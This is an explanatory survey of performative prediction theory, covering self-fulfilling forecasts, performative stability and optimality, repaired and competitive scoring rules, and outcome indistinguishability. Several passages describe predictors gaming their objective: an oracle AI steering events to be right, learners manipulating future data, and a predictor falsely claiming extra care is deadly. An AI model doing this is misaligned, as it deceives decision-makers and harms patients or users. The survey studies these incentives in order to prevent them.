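# Outcome indistinguishability and performative omniprediction as alternatives to loss minimization

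## Forecasts that change the outcomes they predict

Performative prediction is the branch of machine learning theory that studies forecasts that change the outcomes they predict. Statisticians usually assume that forecasts don't affect outcomes. A weather model does not affect the rain, so one can judge it by comparing its forecasts with what fell. Forecasts about people often do affect what happens, because someone reads them and acts on them. This makes it less clear what it means for a forecast to be right, and what a system will learn to do if its designers reward it for being right.

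*Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2023) starts from the early-warning systems that American school districts use to prevent dropout. Such a system estimates each student's chance of graduating, and the district sends extra help to those with low estimates. Suppose the system correctly marks a student as likely to drop out, the extra help works, and the student graduates. Anyone who later compares the forecast with the record will count an error, although the forecast described the student's prospects well and served the district's purpose.

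Wisconsin ran a system of this kind from 2012 to 2023. As *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes it, each student received an estimated probability of on-time graduation and a risk category of low, moderate or high. The state didn't tell schools how to act on the scores, and nobody systematically collected data on the help that followed. Without such data, a wrong forecast could mean that the system misjudged the student or that the school changed the student's course. The warnings may also have changed little. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2025) questions how much individual predictions add where high inequality drives the outcomes. The story of the rescued student therefore illustrates a mechanism and is not a finding about schools.

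A forecast can also make itself true. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* considers a man of 62 who is in a coma after a cardiac arrest. Tests suggest severe brain damage, so his physicians and family withdraw life-sustaining treatment, and he dies. The decision may well be reasonable, but if the prognosis was mistaken, nobody can find out, because the record shows a poor prognosis followed by a death.

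Such a forecast can do harm on a larger scale and still appear to perform well. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives palliative radiotherapy to all its end-stage cancer patients and wants to treat fewer. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumor growth, and then treats only the patients with the best predicted survival. But fast-growing tumors, which lower predicted survival, respond better to radiotherapy. The policy therefore withholds treatment from the patients who would have benefited, and they die sooner. The gap in survival between the two groups widens, so the model still ranks patients well after deployment.

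### Loss and calibration

A loss is a rule that gives a number to each pair of forecast and outcome, with lower numbers for better results. Let y be 1 if an event happens and 0 if it does not, and let v be the forecast probability. The squared loss is (v − y)². If the true probability of the event is q, the expected squared loss works out as

(v − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is zero when the forecaster reports v = q. The second term measures the inherent uncertainty of the event, which is largest when q is one half and zero when the event is certain or impossible. As long as the forecast does not affect q, the forecaster cannot change the second term, so the best policy is to report q. A loss is proper if reporting the true probability minimizes its expected value. (Much of the literature uses proper scoring rules, which are the same thing with the sign reversed.) Oesterheld, Treutlein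 and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that this guarantee of honesty assumes predictions cannot influence outcomes.

Calibration is a different standard, which requires that the event occur in a fraction v of the cases given forecast v. For example, 80% of the students given an 80% forecast should graduate. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, treats this as the basic condition for a valid probability forecast. Calibration alone is a fairly weak condition. In a district where 90% of students graduate, a system that reports 90% for every student is calibrated but gives schools no information about whom to help.

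### The response map and performative risk

Performativity is the power of a prediction or decision to change the outcome it concerns. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the term into machine learning, using the example of a bank that charges an applicant a high interest rate because it estimates that the applicant is likely to default. The high rate makes default more likely. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) notes that a prediction can either cause or prevent the outcome it forecasts. For example, people watch what a video platform displays based on its predictions of what they will watch, while drivers who hear that a road is clear will fill it.

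In the general theory, deploying a model may change everything about the data, including which people appear in it and what their recorded features are. Loan applicants may change their payment patterns to get a better score from a credit model. Kim and Perdomo narrow the problem to what they call outcome performativity, in which a prediction can change a person's outcome y but not their recorded features x. The school example fits this well, because a warning in ninth grade may affect whether a student graduates but cannot affect the eighth-grade test scores it was based on.

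Under this restriction, a single function, the response map p*(x, ŷ), describes how the world reacts. It gives the true probability of the outcome for a person with features x when decision or forecast ŷ is issued. For a hypothetical student, it might be 0.6 if the school does nothing and 0.9 if it assigns a tutor. A person with features x arrives, someone chooses ŷ, and the outcome then occurs with probability p*(x, ŷ). The map can be arbitrarily complex and is generally unknown. For example, a district that tutors every student at risk cannot observe what would have happened to them without a tutor.

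Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, write D(f) for the data that result from deploying predictor f, and Risk(h, D(f)) for the expected loss of predictor h on those data, where h may differ from f. The performative risk of f is Risk(f, D(f)), its expected loss on the outcomes that its own use brings about.

### Stability and optimality

When predictions affect outcomes (performativity), "the best predictor in a class" can mean two things instead of one. Let f be the predictor in use and h any rival in the comparison class.

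f is performatively stable if Risk(f, D(f)) ≤ Risk(h, D(f)) for every h.

f is performatively optimal if Risk(f, D(f)) ≤ Risk(h, D(h)) for every h.

The two definitions have the same left-hand side and differ only in the outcomes used to evaluate the rival h. Stability uses the outcomes that f caused, and optimality uses the outcomes that h itself would cause.

This small difference matters a good deal in practice because checking stability requires only the current predictor's data, while checking optimality requires knowing how the world would have responded to predictors that nobody deployed. If no rival fits the current predictor's data better, the predictor is stable, and retraining on those data gives no reason to change it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, compare stable points to echo chambers because the data a stable model generates never contradict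 it, even where a better model exists.

Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the stable and optimal solutions have simple formulas. A feature x is either +1 or −1. The model forecasts ½ + θx, where θ is a number to be chosen, and the event then occurs with probability ½ + μx + εθx. The parameter μ measures how informative the feature is on its own, and ε measures how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. Under squared loss, the stable choice is θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

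Suppose μ = ε = 0.2 and x = +1. The stable model forecasts 75%, and the event then happens 75% of the time. The optimal model forecasts about 83%, and the event happens about 77% of the time. The optimal model overstates the probability by between six and seven points, but its expected squared loss is lower, at 0.183 against 0.1875. Overstating the probability increases the squared gap between the forecast and the true probability, but it reduces the variance of the outcome by more, because it moves the true probability further from 50%. Minimizing squared loss therefore doesn't produce a truthful forecast here, even though squared loss is proper.

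Stability is more closely connected with truthfulness. Perdomo and colleagues observe that it implies a kind of calibration against the outcomes that follow from acting on the predictions, rather than against past outcomes. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that having both kinds of calibration would defeat the purpose of a prognosis model in medicine. If the model is well calibrated on the historical data and again after doctors begin to use it, its use has not changed the outcomes, and it did not help doctors choose treatments.

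### Fixed points and steering

A fixed point is a forecast that equals the probability of the outcome once the forecast is published. For a person with features x, it is a forecast v with p*(x, v) = v. In the example above, 75% is a fixed point and 83% is not. Economists proved in the 1950s that a fixed point exists whenever the outcome responds continuously to the forecast, but there may be several, and they may be very different.

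Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability p that a certain bank will suffer a run. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money, and the true probability of a run becomes

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

This equals p at 10%, 60% and 90%. Any of these forecasts would be exactly right once published, so accuracy alone cannot determine which one to publish, and the choice strongly affects what happens to the bank.

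Squared loss is a poor way to choose among them. At a fixed point the first term of the expected loss is zero, which leaves p(1 − p). This is 0.09 at both 10% and 90%, so the loss is the same whether the bank will probably survive or probably fail. Forecasts that are not fixed points can have an even lower loss. If the newspaper announces a run as certain, the probability of a run rises to 94.6% and the expected loss falls to 0.054, the lowest possible value. A model that minimized squared error while accounting for the readers' response would therefore announce the run and largely cause it.

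A forecast that is accurate because issuing it moved the outcome toward it is a self-fulfilling forecast. (Oesterheld and colleagues apply the term to every fixed point, which is broader. A correct weather forecast is a fixed point too, but only because publishing it changes nothing.) Steering means choosing a prediction or decision for its effect on the outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show how steering enters the performative risk by comparing a new predictor f with the predictor g that produced the current data:

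Risk(f, D(f)) = Risk(f, D(g)) + [Risk(f, D(f)) − Risk(f, D(g))].

The equation is true by cancellation, but it separates two ways to achieve a low loss. The first is ordinary learning, which makes the first term small by fitting the world as it is. The second is to make the bracket negative by changing the world so that outcomes are easier to predict.

Steering is sometimes legitimate. The school district bought its system to change who graduates. Kim and Perdomo contrast the squared loss with the loss 1 − y, which doesn't depend on the forecast and is lower when a student graduates. A decision-maker who minimizes 1 − y is openly steering toward a goal that somebody chose. Steering is a concern when nobody asked for it, where the stated aim is accuracy and changing people turns out to be an easy way to achieve it.

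### Why rewarding accuracy can reward predictability

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) raised this worry about content recommendation in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. If a company scores a recommender by how accurately it predicts clicks, the recommender can raise its score by predicting better or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues built a simple test to see whether learning systems would discover the second route. The system forecast two random numbers, each zero on average, so zero was the best forecast for both. But a forecast above 0.5 for one number removed the variation in the other at the next step, reducing later errors.

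Learners trained by ordinary gradient methods passed the test and kept to the honest forecasts. They failed at high rates when the researchers added an outer loop that trained several learners side by side and periodically copied the most successful. In a simulated recommender, the same outer loop made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. The researchers built the possibility of drift into that simulation, so it doesn't show how far real users' interests can be moved. The results do suggest that seemingly harmless details of training can affect whether a system exploits its own influence, even when the performance measure stays the same.

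Measured accuracy can also rise when the system learns nothing. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) asked 201 people to take either one box or two in each of five rounds, after telling them that an AI had predicted their choice. There were no real predictions, and each person was assigned one fixed answer for all five rounds. The measured accuracy of these answers rose from 50.7% to 59.2% as people adapted. Most of the rise came from people whose assigned answer was "two boxes". Their second box was always empty, so anyone who learned from experience would take both. This seems a mild form of self-fulfilling prophecy, but an observer who saw only the accuracy figures would have concluded that the AI was improving.

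The question is somewhat urgent because language models are now commonly used for forecasting. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems in use in finance, health and energy, where proper scoring rules are the standard measure for probability forecasts, and lists feedback between deployed forecasts and outcomes as future work. The question also matters for AI safety. Oesterheld and colleagues discuss the proposal for an "oracle AI", which would make forecasts and pursue no goals of its own. Such a system would be less safe than it sounds if rewarding it for good forecasts also rewarded it for arranging events.

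Researchers have proposed three targets for a predictor whose forecasts change outcomes. The first is to minimize a loss measured on the outcomes that the predictor itself causes. The second, from Kim and Perdomo, is to model how the outcome responds to every available decision, test the modeled outcomes against real ones, and leave the choice of loss to whoever later makes the decision. The third, which Perdomo proposed more recently, is to publish forecasts that match the outcomes they bring about, both overall and within many groups of cases.

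## The case for minimizing a loss, and for repairing it

Minimizing a loss is the default approach in machine learning, and there are good reasons to keep it when forecasts affect outcomes. The designer states one objective, the performative risk, and can compare any two models by deploying both and measuring the risk of each. The loss doesn't have to measure accuracy. For example, a school district could use one that counts the students who fail to graduate and adds the cost of tutoring.

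The framework of Perdomo and colleagues is also very general. It covers loan applicants who adapt to a credit model (strategic classification), a case that Kim and Perdomo give up by considering only effects on outcomes. Kehrenberg and colleagues add that it also covers adversarial attacks, where someone slightly alters an input to change a classifier's answer. They treat the problem as a special case of reinforcement learning, with the deployment of a model as the action and its risk as the (negative) reward, which makes many existing algorithms relevant. The problem is in one respect easier than ordinary trial and error, because whoever deploys a model sees all the resulting data and not only the model's risk.

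### Repeated retraining

The simplest general method is repeated retraining, which means deploying a model, fitting a new model to the resulting data, deploying that one, and so on. Suppose that an event happens with probability 0.2 + 0.5p when a forecaster publishes the probability p. If the forecaster starts at 0, the event happens 20% of the time, so a model fitted to those data forecasts 0.2. Publishing 0.2 raises the frequency to 30%, and publishing 0.3 raises it to 35%. The forecasts approach 0.4, a fixed point and an honest forecast, since the event happens exactly 40% of the time when 0.4 is published. Each round halves the remaining distance because a change in the forecast changes the event's probability by half as much.

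Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges in this way under three conditions. Let θ be the list of numbers that defines a model. First, the data must have limited sensitivity, meaning that a change in θ shifts the data by at most ε times the size of the change. (The shift is the Wasserstein distance, roughly how far data points must move on average to turn one distribution into the other.) Second, the loss must be β-smooth, meaning that when a data point moves, the slope of the loss in θ changes by at most β times the distance moved. Third, the loss must be γ-strongly convex in θ, so that it curves upward at a rate of at least γ and has a single minimum. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, so retraining converges whenever ε < γ/β. For squared loss in the example, β and γ are both 2 and ε is 0.5, so the factor is one half.

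Outside this range, retraining can fail. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives the example of a quantity whose average is ε times the forecast. Each round of retraining multiplies the forecast by ε, so the forecasts grow without limit if ε is greater than 1. Strong convexity is also a demanding condition that neural networks generally don't meet. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) works around this by letting the data depend on the model's predictions rather than directly on its parameters, but it needs stronger assumptions about how the data respond.

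### A proper loss that rewards a false forecast

Retraining found the honest forecast in the example, but it did not find the lowest loss. With q = 0.2 + 0.5p as the true probability, the squares in the expected loss (p − q)² + q(1 − q) cancel and leave

performative risk = 0.2 + 0.1p.

The performative risk under squared loss is 0.24 at the honest forecast of 0.4 and falls to its minimum of 0.20 at p = 0. Although squared loss is proper, a forecaster who minimizes performative risk therefore predicts that the event is impossible, and it then happens 20% of the time.

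The reason is fairly general. Near an honest forecast, a small misreport barely reduces accuracy, because (p − q)² is flat at its minimum. But the misreport also moves q, and q(1 − q) changes in proportion. Some small misreport therefore improves the score unless q is exactly one half or the forecast has no influence. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a version of this for every strictly proper scoring rule. For any fixed point that gives every outcome a probability strictly between zero and one, they construct a mild response function for which it is the only fixed point but another report scores better. They also show that, under fairly weak conditions, the best report for a randomly drawn smooth response function is almost never a fixed point, except perhaps where it gives some outcome a probability of zero. The assumption that fails here is that neither the forecaster nor the client can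 influence the event, which McCarthy stated explicitly in 1956, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes.

Switching to another standard loss produces a different forecast, but it is still false. With logarithmic loss, the usual loss for training language models, the best report in the example is about 18%, but the event then happens about 29% of the time.

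A defender of loss minimization can reply that the designer chose the wrong loss. Miller and colleagues themselves say that the choice of loss in social settings must balance accuracy against the model's other effects. Suppose the event is that a student passes an exam, and that a low forecast discourages studying. Squared loss favors a forecast of 0%, which leads to a pass rate of 20%. The loss 1 − y, which counts failures, favors a forecast of 100%, which leads to a pass rate of 70%, the best available result for the students. However, 30% of the students still fail, so the published 100% is no longer a useful forecast, and someone who wants to use the number as information needs a different method.

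### How far stable models fall short

In their original paper, Perdomo and colleagues gave some reason to think the choice between stability and optimality would matter little. They proved that stable and optimal models lie within 2Lε/γ of each other, where L measures how strongly the loss reacts to a change in the data. Miller and colleagues show that L can be so large that the bound is uninformative.

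Their main example has a single data point z, which always equals εθ, and the loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ². The performative risk is therefore (γ/2 − εβ)θ². If ε lies between γ/(2β) and γ/β, retraining converges to θ = 0, which has the highest risk of any model. The gap in risk between it and the best model can be arbitrarily large, depending on the range of θ. In another example, the outcome averages θ times a feature x, so any deployed model is right on average. Every model is stable, and retraining does not help choose among them, although their risks differ widely.

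These examples show that stability guarantees little about the loss. Whether that is a fault depends on the loss. In a third example from Miller and colleagues, a quantity has the same average μ whatever anyone forecasts, but its standard deviation is ε times the forecast. The stable forecast is μ. The optimal forecast, which minimizes expected squared loss, is μ/(1 + ε²), because a lower forecast makes the quantity less variable. With μ = 10 and ε = 1, the optimal forecast is 5, and its expected loss is half that of the stable forecast. Miller and colleagues count this against stability, since the gap in expected loss grows with μ². But the stable forecast equals the true average of 10, which the optimal forecast understates by half.

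For a designer who does want the lowest performative risk, the main obstacle is that the risk may have many local minima even when the loss is convex. Miller and colleagues show that the risk is convex, which rules this out, when ε ≤ γ/(2β), half the threshold for retraining, and a condition they call mixture dominance holds. Mixture dominance means that any fixed model's loss on the data caused by a blend of two models is no higher than the same blend of its losses on the data that the two cause separately. In the exam example, ε is exactly γ/(2β), which is why the risk is a straight line. For some common kinds of response, such as one that adds a fixed multiple of θ to every data point, the risk can be convex however strong the effect is.

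Convexity lets the designer find the optimum by trial and error, but this is slow. With d parameters, general methods need on the order of d²/Δ² samples to come within Δ of the lowest risk. Miller and colleagues propose a two-stage method for additive responses. The designer deploys a series of randomly chosen models, estimates from the results how the data depend on the model, and then minimizes the risk in simulation. This takes on the order of d/Δ samples if the data have about as many dimensions as the model has parameters.

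Experiments with the two-stage method used a simulator of loan applicants who adjust their features to get a better credit score. When applicants responded weakly, the two-stage method and a general trial-and-error method both reached clearly higher accuracy than versions of retraining. The two-stage method needed a few thousand samples, while the general method had not fully converged after a million. The test favored the two-stage method because the simulated applicants responded in exactly the form it assumes. Outside a simulator, the first stage would mean making loan decisions with randomly chosen models, which a bank or its regulator is unlikely to accept.

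### Repairing the scoring rule

If the aim is an honest forecast, one can keep rewarding the predictor but look for a better reward. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds audits to the standard model and constructs a simple class of scoring rules that removes the incentive to manipulate. Oesterheld and colleagues study what scoring rules can achieve on their own.

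For an event with two outcomes, any smooth proper scoring rule comes from a convex function G. If the forecaster reports p and the true probability is q, the expected score is G(p) + G′(p)(q − p). Now let q depend on p, with slope α. Setting the derivative of the score to zero gives, for a best report strictly between 0 and 1,

p − q = α · G′(p)/G″(p).

The left side is the dishonesty of the report. To keep it small, G's curvature must be large relative to its slope, which is true everywhere if G′ is exponential. If G′(p) = e^(Kp), the dishonesty is at most α/K. With K = 50, the best report in the exam example is 42%, and the event then happens 41% of the time. A designer who knows a limit on the forecast's influence can therefore choose K to make the best report as honest as desired.

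The drawback is that the stakes become extremely uneven. The rule penalizes a misreport of a given size about 4,000 times as heavily when the true probability is two thirds as when it is one half. Oesterheld and colleagues remark that nobody would pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near one half, and that an AI model trained this way might predict poorly wherever the stakes are low. They also prove that every scoring rule with a comparable guarantee has this defect, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. It persists even among probabilities between a quarter and three quarters.

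The repaired rule also still favors either the highest or the lowest fixed point, depending on its design. In the bank-run example, the exponential rule above would favor a published probability a little over 90%, close to the fixed point at which the bank will probably fail. A mirror-image rule would favor the fixed point near 10%, but the designer would have to know in advance whether a high or a low probability was desirable.

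With three or more outcomes the repair fails. For any given limit on the forecast's influence, every proper scoring rule has an error of at least a certain size in some cases, and when the influence is small this size is at least proportional to it. To see how large the errors might be, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 1,000 random linear responses over five outcomes and computed the best report under the quadratic score (52 of the runs did not finish in time). The average distance between the reported and the actual distribution was 0.10, and in a quarter of the runs it was about 0.14 or more. The responses were artificial, so these figures are weak evidence about any real forecasting problem, but they suggest that the errors need not be negligible.

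Oesterheld and colleagues seem more hopeful about changing what the predictor optimizes. If it treats the distribution of outcomes as given while choosing its report, and repeats this as the outcomes respond, its reports can converge to a fixed point. Repeated retraining, repeated gradient descent, and prediction markets in which each trader is small all work this way. If there are several fixed points, accidents such as the starting point determine which one emerges. The procedure does not favor fixed points that are easy to predict, as long as training creates no hidden incentive of its own. This approach gives up performative optimality in favor of stability. It yields honest forecasts but leaves the bank's survival to chance.

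### Competition between predictors

One can also ask for a separate forecast for each action the reader might take. A forecast affects the outcome only through the reader's reaction, so a forecast that takes that reaction as given should have no further influence. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) explains why this isn't enough and proposes a remedy.

In Hudson's example, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted mortality is over 70%. For a certain type of patient, mortality is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No single forecast is a fixed point, and retraining would move the forecast back and forth across the threshold. A forecast of exactly 70% has the lowest expected squared loss, 0.13, but it doesn't trigger the extra care, so 90% of these patients die. Any forecast high enough to save most of them would have an expected loss of at least 0.41.

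Suppose the unit instead asks for two mortality forecasts, one with extra care and one without. If the predictor honestly answers 20% with the care and 90% without it, the unit provides the care and the predictor's expected loss is 0.16. The predictor can lower that loss to 0.09 by falsely claiming that extra care would raise mortality above 90%, because the unit then withholds the care and only the 90% forecast is tested. Nobody can detect the false claim because no patient receives the extra care. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that this problem has no solution with a single predictor if the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best and the scoring rule treats all outcomes alike. The second condition matters because a rule that favored good outcomes would require the designer to specify which outcomes are good.

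Hudson's remedy uses at least two predictors and scores each on its accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. A more predictable action raises every predictor's accuracy, so if all are equally well informed and honest, the gains cancel and none benefits from influencing the choice of action. Once the decision-maker has chosen an action, a predictor cannot affect the others' accuracy, so it maximizes its own score by reporting honestly.

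The decision-maker also needs a suitable way to combine conflicting forecasts. In the main version, it uses only the most favorable forecast for each action. If both predictors falsely claim that extra care is deadly, either one can gain by reporting the true figure of 20%. The unit then believes that forecast and provides the care, and the honest predictor wins by a large margin. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, where no predictor can gain by changing its report alone, the decision-maker takes the action it would have preferred had it known the truth, and all the predictors report honestly on that action. Their forecasts for other actions may still be wrong. If the decision-maker chooses at random among the actions it finds acceptable, honest reporting becomes strictly best for all of those actions, and the decision-maker never has to risk a terrible action to encourage honesty.

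Hudson also proves that only scoring rules of this competitive form can achieve the result without favoring particular outcomes, so an incentive for honesty is unlikely to arise by accident.

Hudson ran small experiments in an artificial environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight context variables. A randomly initialized neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated decision-maker chose among the actions based on the forecasts. Training deliberately let each model learn from its own effect on the choice. Models trained in the ordinary way became the most accurate about the chosen action, but their accuracy across all eight actions fell sharply after an early rise, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With competitive scoring, both measures of accuracy rose and the decision-maker's results kept improving.

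A second experiment started with models that had already learned to manipulate the choice. Competition between two slightly different versions of the same model removed the manipulation faster and more completely than blocking the model from learning through its effect on the choice. Competition between identical copies did about as well as blocking. These results show that the mechanism can work in training, but not yet that it works with realistic forecasts or decisions.

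A more serious difficulty is that the proofs assume all the predictors know the true probabilities. If one predictor knows nothing and always spreads its forecast evenly over the outcomes, its logarithmic score never changes. Subtracting this constant from the better-informed predictor's score does not change its incentives, so they are the same as if it were the only predictor. Using two copies of one model would reduce this problem if each copy treats the other's report as outside its control.

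It is also unclear how to fit the mechanism into pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns to predict existing text. The model's predictions cannot change that text, so competitive scoring has nothing to correct at this stage. The model might still begin to exploit its influence later, when people act on its forecasts, and Hudson lists this as one way the problem could arise. Developers could mix artificial decision problems into pretraining, with simple AI systems as the decision-makers, but the model might learn to be honest only in those exercises.

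### Learning from people who react

Most of this theory concerns entire populations. In practice, an organization trains a model on a sample and hopes it will work for everyone else. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) ask how much an organization can learn from its training data when the people in the sample, the wider population or both react to the predictions.

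The proven upper limits on how much worse a model can perform on the population than on its training data depend on n, the number of people in the sample, and m, the largest number whose data change in any one round of retraining. For a fixed number of rounds, the limit shrinks to zero as the sample grows only if m/n also shrinks to zero. If 3% of people react however large the sample is, collecting more data does not bring the limit to zero. When the reactions are strong enough, the limit also grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

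In the worst case, the people in the sample behave as the model predicts while the population does the opposite. A navigation company might test an app on San Francisco drivers who always take the routes it recommends, then release it across the Bay Area to drivers who always avoid them. The training loss would be very low, but it would be a badly misleading estimate of the loss after release.

Rodemann and colleagues illustrate the limits with German labor market records. Their sample contains 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, of whom 1,816 had at least one recorded feature change within 14 days. For a model that predicts long unemployment, they find with 95% confidence that the logarithmic loss on the population exceeds the training loss by at most 0.3. Sampling error accounts for only 0.01 of this, and the 3% of people whose records changed account for the other 0.29. The guarantee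 is loose, since always predicting 50% gives a loss of only 0.69. The records don't include any real model's predictions, so the exercise demonstrates the calculation and not an actual effect of forecasts.

Rodemann and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. They show only that the guarantee weakens as more people react, and actual performance could hold up better. They advise deploying the model fitted to the original data, because it has the tightest guarantee, and using data from later rounds to estimate how many people will react. This advice goes against the usual practice of retraining on the latest data, and it is in some tension with a theory in which retraining is the main way to reach a stable model.

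### The loss comes first, and the optimum is hard to find

Kim and Perdomo raise two objections that would remain even if all these repairs worked. One is that the designer must choose the loss before training. In the exam example, squared loss leads to a forecast of 0, logarithmic loss to about 18%, and the loss 1 − y to 100%. A model trained for one of these purposes is of little use for the others. If a school district later decides to give more weight to the cost of tutoring, it must minimize a new performative risk, and its old data may not show how students would respond to decisions that score well under the new loss.

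The other objection is that performative optimality is hard to reach without strong assumptions. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that finding the optimum usually requires exploring how the data respond to the whole range of possible models, even when the response is smooth. Step-by-step methods are guaranteed to find it only if the performative risk is convex. Without convexity, methods that assume no particular form of response can take exponentially long.

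Both objections would be much weaker if the designer knew the response map. Kim and Perdomo observe that when predictions affect only outcomes, the map p*(x, ŷ) determines the best decision for every person under every loss. They don't assume that anyone can learn the whole map. With their performative omnipredictor, they try to learn enough of it to make good decisions for any loss in a given collection.

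## Outcome indistinguishability and omniprediction when forecasts have no effect

Performative omniprediction extends a theory that computer scientists first developed for ordinary prediction, where forecasts don't affect outcomes. Here the response map p*(x, ŷ) doesn't depend on ŷ, so it reduces to p*(x), the true probability that a person with features x has the outcome y = 1. A predictor p gives each person a forecast p(x). Nobody observes p*(x), only whether the outcome occurred.

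In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) ask what such a forecast can mean when the event happens only once. If a predictor uses only a patient's age and the shape of a tumor, a forecast of 70% can mean that 70% of patients with those features survive. But if it uses the whole genome, hardly any two patients are alike, so there is no group of identical patients among whom to count survivors. The paper instead treats the predictor as a model that generates outcomes, and requires those outcomes to look like the real ones.

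### Testing modeled outcomes against real ones

To make this precise, keep the real people but replace each real outcome y with a modeled outcome ỹ, which is 1 with probability p(x). A test A takes a person's features, the forecast and an outcome, and returns 1 (accept) or 0 (reject). The predictor satisfies outcome indistinguishability (OI) with error ε if, for every test A in a chosen collection,

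|Pr[A(x, p(x), y) = 1] − Pr[A(x, p(x), ỹ) = 1]| ≤ ε.

A predictor passes if the test accepts real and modeled outcomes at rates that differ by at most ε. The word "test" is slightly misleading, because a higher acceptance rate is not better.

The idea comes from cryptography and the theory of pseudorandomness. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random input into a long string that no efficient program can tell apart from coin flips. OI reverses the roles: the real world may follow complicated deterministic laws, and the predictor supplies a simple random model that efficient tests cannot tell apart from it. For example, half of a population might be certain to develop a disease and the other half certain not to, with no efficient computation able to guess who is in which half. A forecast of 50% for everyone would then pass every efficient test, although each true probability is 0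 or 1.

Dwork and colleagues show that testing forecasts directly against the true probabilities is too strict. If outcomes are nearly deterministic, passing even one simple test of this kind would require the predictor to recover the true probabilities almost exactly, which is often impossible.

### Four levels of access

Dwork and colleagues define four versions of OI, which differ in how much information about the predictor a test may use. They imagine a medical board auditing a program that estimates five-year survival. The board receives patient files with either real or modeled outcomes, and the program passes if the board cannot tell which.

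- In no-access OI, the board has only the files.
- In sample-access OI, it also has the program's forecast for each patient in the files.
- In oracle-access OI, it may run the program on any other patient it likes.
- In code-access OI, it may read the program's code.

No-access OI corresponds to multiaccuracy, which requires forecasts to be right on average within every group in a chosen collection. Sample-access OI corresponds to multicalibration, which requires forecasts to be calibrated within every such group. In both cases, one can translate a collection of tests into a collection of groups of about the same complexity, and back, with a small change in the permitted error.

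Oracle access makes tests stronger only if the board can choose its queries after it has seen a patient's file. If it had to make all its queries beforehand and keep a short summary of the answers, sample-access tests could be just as strong. The two upper levels can take far more computation to satisfy, but Dwork and colleagues conclude from their extra strength that if courts use risk scores, auditors should be able to query the scoring program and not just read its past scores.

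Multiaccuracy and multicalibration are older than OI. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) proposed multicalibration to protect against discrimination, since forecasts can be calibrated for a whole population but badly wrong for a minority within it. It also proved that for any collection of large groups, there is a multicalibrated predictor only slightly more complex than the descriptions of the groups, however complicated the true probabilities are.

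### From tests to average errors

When the outcome is either 0 or 1, OI reduces to a simple condition on forecast errors. Any test can be written as

A(x, p, y) = A(x, p, 0) + y · c(x, p), where c(x, p) = A(x, p, 1) − A(x, p, 0).

The function c measures how much the result of the test depends on the outcome. The first term is the same for real and modeled outcomes, so it cancels when we subtract one acceptance rate from the other. The modeled outcome ỹ equals p on average, so the difference between the two rates is

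the average of c(x, p) · (y − p).

Passing the test exactly therefore means that this average is zero. An auditor can estimate it from real records without simulating outcomes. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, use this derivation for tests that depend only on the forecast and the outcome. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) defines OI error directly as this average, for any finite collection of tests.

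The familiar properties differ only in the choice of c:

| c(x, p) is 1 for these cases and 0 for all others | Property if the average is zero |
|---|---|
| Everyone | Forecasts are right on average |
| Members of a group | Multiaccuracy (for every group) |
| Cases with forecast v | Calibration (for every v) |
| Members of a group with forecast v | Multicalibration (for every group and every v) |

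A small example shows how much the choice matters. A clinic forecasts whether patients have a bacterial infection, and it gives every patient either 30% or 70%. Later tests show who was infected:

| | Forecast 30% | Forecast 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Younger patients | 10 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Older patients | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| All patients | 60 of 200 | 140 of 200 |

The forecasts are calibrated overall, because 30% and 70% of the patients in the two columns were infected. They are also right on average within each age group, where the average forecast is 50% and half the patients were infected. But they are not calibrated within either group. They are too cautious for younger patients, and for older patients they give no information about who was infected.

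One test accepts a record if the patient is younger, has a forecast of 70% and is infected. It accepts 90 of the 400 real records (22.5%), but on average only 70 of 400 modeled ones (17.5%). The formula gives the same gap of five percentage points, because c is 1 for a quarter of the patients and their average error is 0.2.

A failed test also shows how to improve the forecasts. In this example, the clinic can raise the forecast for this quarter of its patients to 90%. Dwork and colleagues build OI predictors by repeatedly finding a test that the current predictor fails and shifting the forecasts in the direction of c. Each shift brings the forecasts closer to the true probabilities in squared distance, so the process must end.

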